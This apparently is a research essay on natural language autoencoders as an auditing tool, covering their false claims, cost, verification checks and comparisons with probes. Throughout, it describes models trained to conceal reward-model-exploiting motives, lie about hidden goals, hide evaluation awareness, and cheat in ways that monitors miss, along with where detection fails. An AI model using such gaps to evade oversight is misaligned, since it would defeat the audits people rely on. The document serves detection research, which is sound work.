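- Its claims about what the model represents are true.

A false explanation can still be good enough for recovery and identification. Suppose an activation has only three entries, which measure how much the text resembles verse, how much it concerns animals, and which rhyme the model is planning. The third entry is positive for "rabbit" and negative for "habit". At the end of the carrot line the activation is (3, 2, 0.3), so the model is planning to rhyme on "rabbit".

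The verbalizer writes "a comic verse about an animal, whose next line will end on 'habit'". The reconstructor turns this into (3, 2, −0.3), with a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36. If always guessing the mean activation gives an average squared error of 9, the FVE is 1 − 0.36/9 = 0.96. The explanation also picks out the right activation from others. A story about a dog might have the activation (0, 2, 0), which is a squared distance of 9.09 from the reconstruction, so the carrot line is by far the closest match. But the explanation is wrong about the word the next line will end on, which is the only part an auditor couldn't have learned by reading the carrot line.

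An explanation that included "rabbit" would have raised the FVE to 1, and one that left out the rhyme would have given 0.99. Training therefore favors the truth only slightly here, because the planned rhyme is such a small part of the activation.

How hard a claim is to check depends on what it is about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes claims about the input text, claims about what the activation encodes, and claims about the model's whole computation, such as what it intends. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading the transcript. The other two kinds are much harder to check, and they are the reason for using a verbalizer.

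### How often NLAs are wrong about the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation in claims about the text. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on text similar to the model's training data and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each explanation's claims, judge whether they were true, and sort them by specificity. For a text about Korean historical records, a thematic claim might be that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty. A claim about an entity might name a particular king, and a claim about a detail might give a supposed quotation.

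*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 percent of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 percent for entities and 24 percent for details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. An auditor can therefore learn something from an explanation's general subject, but should expect most of the names and quotations in it to be wrong.

With more training, reconstruction improved but the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, a judge's average score for the claims fell from 21 percent after the supervised stage to 7.6 percent after reinforcement learning, while FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70. The Opus NLA made far more accurate claims with an FVE of only 0.61. FVE is therefore a poor guide to which NLA makes more accurate claims, although the accuracy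 gap is only approximate because the two projects used different models and judges.

The verbalizer and reconstructor may also have developed a private code, in which words don't have their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change reduced FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on the ordinary meaning. Denamganaï found that, in a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, having another model reword an explanation typically moved the reconstruction only 2 percent as far as substituting an explanation of a different conversation. But about one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25 percent as far, for no reason apparent from the text.

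### Checking claims by recurrence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it recurs in the explanations at nearby tokens. To test this, they explained the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the nine earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

This check takes ten explanations instead of one, which is 1,300 generated tokens if each explanation is 130 tokens long and 5,000 if each is 500. In the budgeting example with 1,000 transcripts, checking all 99,000 explanations would raise the cost of writing them from $26 to $257, but the auditor only needs to check the hits. If 3 percent of the explanations are on-task, there are 2,970 hits, and writing nine more explanations for each adds 3.5 million tokens, or about $7. Having a judge compare each set of ten adds a dollar or two.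 If the auditor has already explained the neighboring tokens, the only extra cost is the judging.

How much more confident should a recurring claim make the auditor? If a share $\pi$ of claims are true, and true and false claims recur at rates $r_T$ and $r_F$, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{recurs}) = \frac{\pi r_T}{\pi r_T + (1-\pi) r_F}$$

Suppose that half of true claims and a fifth of false ones recur (both numbers are invented). A recurring theme would then be true 82 percent of the time, but a recurring detail only 44 percent of the time. False claims could recur more often than that, since neighboring explanations tend to repeat each other.

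Requiring a claim to recur can also lead an auditor to dismiss a true one. In the rigged calculator case, explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. If the model did represent the conflict at that token, an auditor who required repetition would have discarded the evidence.

### Checking claims by deletion

A check that takes less compute is to delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. For an explanation with nine claims, the reconstructor runs once on each of ten versions, the full text and nine with one claim deleted. The verbalizer doesn't have to generate any more text, but a judge still has to separate the claims.

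Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text also hurt more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both patterns held on average but were noisy for individual transcripts, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this test measures how close a claim is to the text, not whether it is true. If the reconstructor were sensitive to truth, related and unrelated falsehoods should affect it equally. True claims may do better only because they tend to be closest to the text. The paper adds that there were no fewer false claims by the end of training, though there should have been if training penalized them.

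This is a good argument against treating reconstruction as proof. An auditor can still use a signal that is only correlated with truth, if the correlation has been measured. It has been measured for claims about the text, but not for claims about what the model believes or intends, because all the deleted claims were about the text.

### Explanations that identify without describing

An independent researcher developed a method similar to Anthropic's NLAs at about the same time and tested how well its descriptions identify activations. A decoder described each of 1,000 activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B in up to 128 tokens, and a second model turned each description back into a vector. Of the 1,000 activations, the one closest to this vector was the original 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

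The descriptions were often wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Linear probes also classified activations better than a judge that read the descriptions. The judge correctly identified the language of a text 51 to 55 percent of the time, close to chance. A decoder trained on text in several languages raised this to 79 to 86 percent.

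The decoder did worse on arithmetic. Given the activation just before the answer to a problem such as "4 * 7 =", it mostly wrote common numbers like 5 or 10, whatever the answer was. For problems of medium difficulty, the decoder left out the first digit of the answer even though the activations contained it, since a linear probe on the same activations found that digit every time.

Denamganaï tested more directly whether a reconstructor can detect a false claim. The experiment used the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and one activation from each of 40 conversations. Another model made small changes to the NLA's explanations. In one case it replaced "trademark" with "copyright", which made one claim false and left eight others as they were. The score of an explanation $c$ was the cosine similarity between its reconstruction and the real activation:

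$$s(c) = \cos\big(AR(c),\, h\big)$$

A useful score should be higher for the original than for the altered version.

| Alternative to the original explanation | Original scored higher | Average increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of another conversation | 100% | 23.9° |
| One claim changed | 60% | 0.06° |
| One word swapped mechanically | 48–51% | 0.05–0.24° |
| Light paraphrase with the same meaning | not reported | 1.78° |

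The original explanation gave a lower reconstruction error than an explanation of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It gave a lower error than a version with one changed claim in 60.2 percent of comparisons, but the 95 percent interval, 47 to 73 percent, includes the 50 percent expected by chance. Paraphrasing the explanation without changing its meaning increased the error about 30 times as much as changing a claim did. For this NLA, the reconstruction depends much more on wording than on whether a particular claim is true.

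The 60 percent is hard to interpret, though, because the experiment assumes that the NLA's own explanation was true. NLAs get many details wrong, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no right answer. If the original claim was true in only half of the comparisons, and the reconstructor did no better than chance in the rest, it would have chosen correctly in 70 percent of the comparisons that had a right answer. If the original claim was true in only a quarter, the figure would be 91 percent. Checking the original claims against the conversations first would show which comparisons had a right answer. The experiment also covered only one NLA and used a small sample, with 35 conversations in the one-claim test.

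*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a general reason to expect such results. Its example is an explanation with two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would barely change the score, but would completely change what an auditor concluded.

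### Editing an explanation and steering the model

A claim about what an activation does can be wrong in a way that shows up in the model's behavior, so it is possible to test it by changing the activation. The reconstructor makes this fairly easy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the explanation at the end of the carrot line and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference, $\Delta$, to the model's real activation at that position:

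$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \|h\| \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

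Inserting the idea of a mouse might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then edited the explanations to describe even numbers as penalized instead of rewarded, without naming any number. Steering with the difference between the original and edited versions made the model choose odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

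*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the state affects the model's choice, but argues that it need not be a belief about rewards. The state could equally represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency toward a certain output, and the same edit would still change the behavior. The paper makes a similar point about evaluation awareness. A state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would respond to the same manipulations as a belief about being tested.

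Even so, steering can rule out some false explanations, which reconstruction alone can't do. The paper proposes steering to check a sample of claims about what activations do. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the auditor should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the claim predicts the result. The paper also recommends reporting these claims separately from those that only identify the activation, and publishing the error rate for claims that can be checked. It would treat that rate as a minimum for claims that can't be checked, although nobody has shown that the two rates are related.

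Steering takes more compute than the other checks. For the reward experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues averaged five explanations of one token and repeated this ten times. At 500 tokens per explanation, testing one claim at one steering strength takes 25,000 generated tokens, plus the model's answers. This is reasonable for a claim that an audit's conclusion depends on, but not for thousands of hits.

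### Whether a verbalizer merely rewrites the input

One objection to NLAs is that they could score well by repeating the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations do sometimes quote whole sentences of it. Explanations are under 500 tokens, too short to copy a whole training text, but copying part of it may be enough. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, without any explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA.

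Reconstruction seems to depend most on what the explanation says about the final token. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, earlier work found that removing the last paragraph of an explanation, which describes that token, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs barely affects it. An NLA whose supervised training used only the last paragraph reached 0.67, compared with 0.70 for a normal one. This helps explain how an NLA can reconstruct well when almost all its statements are false, since its false explanations still usually quoted the final token correctly.

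The best evidence that explanations aren't just copied from the text comes from models that conceal a word. NLA explanations named the word even for prompts that didn't contain it, so the verbalizer can't have copied it from them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports the same result with an activation oracle. The oracle often recovered the word from models trained to hint at it, using activations recorded while they wrote controlled, uninformative text. The word was harder to recover from models trained to refuse.

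For another kind of evidence, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the document itself. The explanations made explicit information that Qwen could not reliably state from the text. Some of the advantage might come from the verbalizer's training, which teaches it to describe texts, rather than from what the activations contained. The method also required up to 9,600 generated tokens per document, for eight explanations at each of four to eight positions. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen just by reading the documents.

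NLAs can do more than rewrite their input, but most of what they write may still be about it. An occasional success with a hidden word doesn't show that any other claim comes from the activation. To test a particular claim, an auditor can give an ordinary language model the text up to the token being explained and ask for the same kind of explanation. If that model makes the same claim, the NLA's version adds little evidence about what the target model was representing.

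### Testing and improving NLAs on auditing tasks

Most tests of NLAs check whether an explanation contains a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing wanted tests closer to the questions an auditor would ask. In one, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then a final question with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered the final question wrongly, they removed its mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to determine whether it had, using an explanation of the activation at the mark. The text doesn't contain the answer the judge needs, because that depends on what Qwen would have done without the mark.

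In another test, Qwen had to look up information with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented an answer without admitting it. Some explanations described the result with phrases such as "mock license records". The judge found signs of fabrication in only about 1 percent of explanations from honest transcripts. Results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

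They then changed the NLA in several ways:

- **More layers.** The verbalizer received activations from 28 layers at once, instead of one. This adds only 27 vectors to the prompt and doesn't lengthen the explanation.
- **Earlier positions.** An attention layer combined the activations from all earlier positions into one additional vector. This mainly helped with dating books.
- **A reward for accuracy.** During 50 extra iterations at the end of training, Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for how well its claims matched the text and several possible continuations.

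The accuracy reward substantially increased the share of claims about the text that were correct, but the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. Computing the reward took about 12,800 calls to the judge, one for each of the 256 activations in every iteration.

When Bazzani and Mossing applied the accuracy reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an academic event, probably at a university. That description is true but not very useful, so an error rate is hard to interpret without also measuring how specific the claims are. Keeping the accuracy stage short largely avoided the vagueness.

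The judge also ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. An NLA trained this way could become much more accurate about the text while remaining just as unreliable about the model. Its correct quotations might then give an auditor too much confidence in its other claims.

With all three changes, the NLA did better on most tests. It did not get better at detecting the influence of hints or guessing a blogger's age, and longer training hadn't helped with either task.

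The researchers also reduced the number of tokens generated to explain long transcripts by averaging the activations in each window and explaining the average, rather than every activation. With windows of 16 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript takes 625 explanations. At 130 tokens each, that is about 81,000 tokens instead of 1.3 million.

Averaging works well only if the information is spread across the window. The concealed words appeared mostly at the start of the model's reply, so wider windows made them harder to find. Signs of fabrication were spread about evenly through the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the window was longer than the passage. Training the NLA on averaged activations helped it recover concealed words from wide windows, but an auditor still has to guess how long the relevant passage is.

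### What more explanations may not fix

Sampling more explanations helps when a verbalizer's explanations sometimes include what the auditor is looking for. If they never do, $p$ is zero in the sampling formula, and no number of explanations will produce a hit.

The NLA may be reading the wrong layer. In the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the hidden motive was to exploit known flaws in the reward model, which scores answers during training. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned the individual habits the model had learned. Someone using only the later layer could have collected thousands of explanations without finding the motive that connected those habits.

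Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect in six models that concealed a word. Their ordinary NLA, trained on layer 24, named the word more reliably when it read an activation from an earlier layer. Reading several layers at once helps, but only if the NLA was trained to do so.

Some information may also be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a model might be unable to describe the trigger that sets off a backdoor, a type of hidden behavior, even though other interpretability methods can detect it. They don't know how common such cases are, and say the problem hasn't prevented their audits from working so far. But an audit that missed something for this reason would look the same as one with nothing to find, so past success is limited evidence. Bersia and Gaintseva found a related weakness in oracles, which can learn not to report a concept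 that their own internal states still contain.

Bazzani and Mossing's test with injected concepts suggests how an auditor can look for such gaps. The auditor adds a vector for a concept, such as being tested, to the model's activations on ordinary documents and counts how many explanations mention a test. With 48 documents and one 130-token explanation for each, this takes about 6,000 generated tokens. If the explanations rarely mention the planted concept, its absence from explanations of a real transcript is very weak evidence that the model did not represent it. If they usually mention it, its absence is somewhat better evidence, although the model's own representation of a test could be fainter than the planted one or take a different form.

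## Deciding when a cheaper tool is enough

Even an accurate explanation is a waste of money if the auditor could have learned the same thing by reading the transcript, asking the model a question, running a probe, or looking up labeled SAE features. No experiment compares all of these with free-text explanations, but several compare some of them, and in most of those a cheaper tool does at least as well.

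### Reading the transcript or asking the model

A strong language model can often infer from the text what a verbalizer would report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model given the full text would probably score highly on all the tasks they used to track their NLAs during training. Those tasks are useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that an auditor needs one.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether access to a model's activations helps predict its behavior. A predictor model reads a transcript and estimates the probability that a claim about how an edit to the prompt would have changed the target model's behavior is true. It uses either the transcript alone or the transcript with an additional tool, which can be an activation oracle, an NLA, or a list of the 15 most active SAE features at each position, with their labels. Bazzani and Mossing report that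 several such techniques, including NLAs, did not improve on the transcript alone. Anyone who can run the target model can more simply edit the prompt and observe the result.

Answering a follow-up question takes a model only a few generated tokens, and the answer can contain much more than the model volunteers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3 percent of the time, but identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time when asked afterwards. The older Opus 4.5 mentioned it 11.0 percent of the time without prompting and identified evaluations 12.5 percent of the time when asked.

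A model asked whether it is being tested may work out the answer only then, and it may lie. The first problem matters to someone who wants to know whether the model's suspicion affected its behavior during the test, but not to someone who just wants to know whether the test is too obvious.

### The auditing game

The best evidence for NLAs comes from a game in which an auditor has to find out why a model behaves strangely. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, the auditor has to discover that the model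 has learned that its odd habits exploit documented flaws in reward models.

In the original game, four teams investigated the model, and the three with access to its training data succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could succeed without that data. Their auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the game. It could always talk to the model, and the researchers varied whether it could also use an NLA, an SAE, or a search of the training data. They trained the NLA and the SAE on generic text without the synthetic documents.

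| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Success in 12 to 15 percent of runs, compared with less than 3 percent without an NLA |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit, because searching alone worked well |
| Pretraining data and all later training data | Higher success rate |

The SAE didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

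Success in 12 to 15 percent of runs is a large improvement, but an auditor couldn't rely on a single run. If runs are independent, the auditor would need 19 to 24 for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 99 or more at a rate below 3 percent. Someone would then have to work out which reports were right.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search everything. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents seemed to assume that the problem came from later training, so they mostly searched the data from that stage when they could. With only the pretraining data available, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. A developer with the same data could tell the agent to search all of it, which would cost much less than training an NLA, but an outside auditor usually doesn't have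 that option.

NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found. They mainly helped the agents connect behaviors they had already noticed to reward-model bias. Someone who only wants a list of odd behaviors can therefore get most of it by talking to the model.

Three details of the setup probably made the game easier for the NLA than a real audit would be:

- **The layer.** The researchers chose theirs because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An ordinary auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose and could have used a later one, where the NLAs missed the motive.
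- **The starting point.** The NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights had already learned about the Oxford paper. It might have recognized the chocolate habit itself, even if the activation encoded only a recipe. This hardly matters in the game, since the model has the knowledge either way. It would matter to an auditor who wanted to know what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe.
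- **The grading.** The researchers added a clause to an existing rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. They thought the old rubric undervalued such evidence, and they adjusted the new one until it matched their own grades on 22 reports. But they did not report how well the grader agreed with them on other reports.

Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. The results do show that an NLA can suggest an explanation that neither conversation nor an SAE provided.

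### Unspoken steps in math problems

A verbalizer would be especially useful if it could reveal reasoning that a model never writes down. To test this, researchers gave the open models with released NLAs about 900 competition math problems and asked them to answer immediately. For each problem, they generated an explanation of the activation at the last position before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded whether the explanation contained a plausible method, intermediate values and a coherent path to the answer.

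One of the best explanations was for a problem on the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma-3-27B answered 2, and the explanation mentioned the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer. Such cases were uncommon. Most explanations also contained irrelevant methods and numbers, and they didn't reliably show what the model was about to answer.

The explanations were even worse at revealing mistakes. Gemma got 763 problems wrong, and only two explanations clearly pointed to a particular error. One was for a problem that asks for the smallest $n$ such that $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite. Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The explanation described a search for the smallest "pseudoprime", a composite number that passes a test for primes, and 561 is a well-known example. But Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone.

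The verbalizer might be doing the same thing, inferring the problem and the answer from the activation and then inventing steps to connect them. The researchers couldn't rule this out. They edited errors out of 65 explanations and steered Gemma with the difference, which corrected 11 answers. Steering with the edit from another, randomly chosen problem corrected 10. Gemma's answers were apparently easy to disturb, so the corrections are weak evidence of whether the explanations were right.

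The models may have been too weak for the test. Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B answered only 15 and 18 percent of the problems correctly, and some wrong answers were probably guesses with no reasoning to report. A larger model that does more reasoning internally could give better results. For now, an auditor who wants to know how an open model reached an answer might as well show the problem and the answer to a stronger model.

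The test also shows that grading explanations can cost more than writing them. Grading cost about $125 per model, while writing 900 explanations of 130 tokens each would cost about 23 cents at the 27B price used earlier.

### Reading a monitor for signs of reward hacking

A weak monitor might notice that an agent is cheating but fail to say so. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa tried to recover this knowledge from three small open models that monitored coding agents. They compared five sources of evidence:

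- the monitor's stated answer to whether the agent had cheated
- the reasoning it wrote before answering
- NLA explanations at eight evenly spaced positions in the transcript
- an NLA explanation at the monitor's answer
- a probe on the activation at the answer

The eight explanations improved on the stated answer on only one of three datasets. The explanation at the answer beat the stated answer on every dataset except the version of Terminal-Wrench that kept the agents' original commentary. The probe did best overall, and the monitor's written reasoning was also more informative than the explanations.

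Bowkis and Africa had to train a word-counting classifier on labeled examples to get these results from the explanations. A small language model with half a billion parameters, asked to judge the explanations without training, did no better than chance, or barely better, though larger models improved on this. But anyone with enough labeled examples to train a classifier on explanations can use them to train a probe instead, without using the verbalizer. This fits an earlier result by Chalnev, cited by Denamganaï, in which linear probes classified activations better than the generated descriptions did.

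Explanations still caught some cases that the written reasoning missed, though the reverse was more common. Bowkis and Africa suggest sending uncertain cases from one classifier to the other. Explanations would be more useful if future models stopped writing their reasoning in readable text.

### Evaluation awareness

Donnelly and colleagues compared three cheaper ways of detecting unspoken evaluation awareness. Normally nobody knows when a model has recognized a test, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put "§" in its response whenever it recognized one, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it.

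They tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the J-lens, and activation oracles, all built from the original model so that none could learn what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each, measured just before the model began reasoning.

| Test data | Probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
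| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

None of the three was reliable. The medians are also somewhat inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best version of each method after seeing the results. On BBH, checking whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" gave an AUROC of 0.97, better than any method in the table.

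The experiment did not include NLAs, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have done better. The symbol is also an imperfect label. It appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exam questions, and the model often left it out on safety tests that the original model had recognized by their intent. Anthropic's measurement with 50 random tokens per transcript used NLAs but had no labels for individual transcripts. Running an NLA on this model would be a useful next experiment.

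### How good a probe can be

Probes do much better when researchers have plenty of relevant training data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labeled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false. They tested the probes on agents with a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", so they didn't have to trust the model's own answer.

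On SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated sabotage tasks, the best probe tested had an AUROC of 0.987. The best language model that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and cost far more to run. The comparison left out the agents' written reasoning, which might have helped the language model.

In another of their tests, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying, so reading the transcript couldn't show which. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

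Their best probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many positions, so it takes more computation than a single dot product. In long episodes from another set of tasks, the researchers also had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false alarms, so an auditor who doesn't know what to ask about would probably get worse results.

### Screening with a probe and explaining what it flags

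An auditor who wants explanations but can't afford them for every transcript can run a probe on everything and explain only the transcripts it flags. The cost is

$$C = N\big[c_s + \big(\pi r + (1-\pi)q\big)\,c_e\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of transcripts, $c_s$ the cost of screening one and $c_e$ the cost of explaining one. The behavior is present in a share $\pi$ of transcripts. The probe flags a share $r$ of these and a share $q$ of the others.

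Nobody appears to have published a measured result for this combination, so this example is only a calculation. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, and 1 percent of them contain the behavior. Suppose also that the probe performs as well as the one that caught lies about a hidden goal, with $r = 0.94$ and $q = 0.03$. It would flag 3,910 transcripts, of which 940 contain the behavior and 2,970 do not.

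The auditor then explains 99 random positions in each flagged transcript, which gave a 95 percent chance of finding the behavior in the earlier budgeting example. If each explanation has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 9 percent of the flagged transcripts without the behavior will produce at least one. Prices are the same as before, and the cost of reading the transcripts includes the forward pass that produces the activations.

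| | Explain every transcript | Explain flagged transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcripts | $60 | $60 |
| Writing explanations | $2,574 | $101 |
| Judging explanations | $594 | $23 |
| Total | $3,228 | $184 |
| Real cases found, out of 1,000 | 950 | 893 |
| False alarms | about 9,300 | about 280 |

Screening reduces the cost by 94 percent and loses 57 real cases. The drop in false alarms may be worth more than the money saved, because a person has to investigate each one. That drop depends on the probe and the judge making different mistakes. If both misclassify exam-style text as evidence of a test, the second stage will confirm many of the first stage's errors.

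The saving mostly disappears if the probe is poor. Suppose it has an AUROC of 0.66, like the best probe for evaluation awareness, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for transcripts with and without the behavior. At a false-positive rate of 3 percent, it would catch only about 10 percent of real cases. To catch 94 percent, it would have to flag 83 percent of the transcripts without the behavior, so the auditor would still have to explain most of the transcripts.

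Checking what the screen missed is also hard. In the example, the 96,090 unflagged transcripts contain 60 real cases, or one in 1,600. Explaining 300 of them and finding nothing would show only that the share is probably below 1 percent, which would still allow for about 960 missed cases. The auditor would have to explain about 4,800 to have a good chance of finding even one. That would cost around $150, nearly as much as the whole screened audit, though still a small part of what screening saved. A less expensive check is to plant known cases among the transcripts and count how many the probe flags. The planted cases should differ from the probe's training data, since real misses probably will too.

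### Using explanations to decide what to probe for

The auditor can also use the tools in the opposite order. They explain a small sample, look for a possible cause in the explanations, and then test that idea on everything with a cheaper method.

Anthropic did something like this with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages. In five transcripts, NLA explanations suggested that the model had decided the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found matching examples. They could have found the same examples without an NLA, but they would have needed another reason to look for them.

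A probe could be the cheaper test for a property inside the model. The 400 explanations in the pilot described earlier would cost about 10 cents, and the trained probe could then run on every position. Getting labels is the hard part. If they come from NLA explanations, the probe will repeat the NLA's mistakes. It is safer to build pairs of texts that differ only in the suspected property, such as a test and a version rewritten to look like ordinary use.

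Even good pairs of prompts may not be enough to produce a working probe. Donnelly and colleagues tested four probes built from pairs contrasting evaluation with deployment, and the probes' median scores were between 0.45 and 0.56, about chance. They got better results from a probe trained on transcripts in which the original model had openly mentioned a test. The auditor should therefore test a new probe on examples made differently from its training examples before using it at scale.

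This order also misses whatever doesn't appear in the pilot. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 percent of transcripts and affects 3 percent of the explanations in each of those transcripts. A pilot with ten explanations from each of 40 random transcripts has a 10 percent chance of finding it. The auditor can improve the odds by choosing transcripts that look strange. In Anthropic's cases of the wrong language and the rigged calculator, the researchers had seen the odd behavior before they used the NLA.

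### A decision rule

The auditor should first ask whether the property is known in advance.

| What the auditor knows | What to try first | When to use NLA explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior would be visible in the text | A language model that reads the transcripts | To look for possible causes |
| The property, with labeled examples | A probe | To investigate flagged transcripts |
| The property, without labeled examples | A follow-up question, or labeled SAE features if they exist | If the model might lie or no feature fits |
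| Some transcripts look odd for no clear reason | Editing the prompt and searching the training data | Early, on a few of those transcripts |
| Nothing specific | A language model that looks for anything odd | On a small random sample |

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding a prompt about the task before probing if the auditor has enough compute, because this needs fewer labeled examples and generalizes well. If compute is limited, it recommends probes that use sparse autoencoder features, which outperformed probes on raw activations.

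The rarer the property, the more transcripts the auditor has to check. If it occurs in a fifth of them, a random sample of a few hundred is enough to estimate the rate, and explaining that sample costs about $10. If it occurs in one transcript in 10,000, the auditor has to check nearly all of them to find more than a few cases, so a probe or a language model that reads the text is the better choice. Most of the transcripts it flags will be false alarms, and explanations can help separate them from the real cases.

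How strict the screen should be depends on how serious a miss would be. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, explaining everything would find 57 more cases for an extra $3,044, or about $53 each. It would also produce some 9,000 more false alarms, which would take about 750 hours to investigate at five minutes each, or 13 hours for each additional case. That is far too much for someone measuring how common a harmless habit is. It could be worth it if each case might be an attempt at sabotage, but lowering the probe's threshold would probably find many of the same cases with less work.
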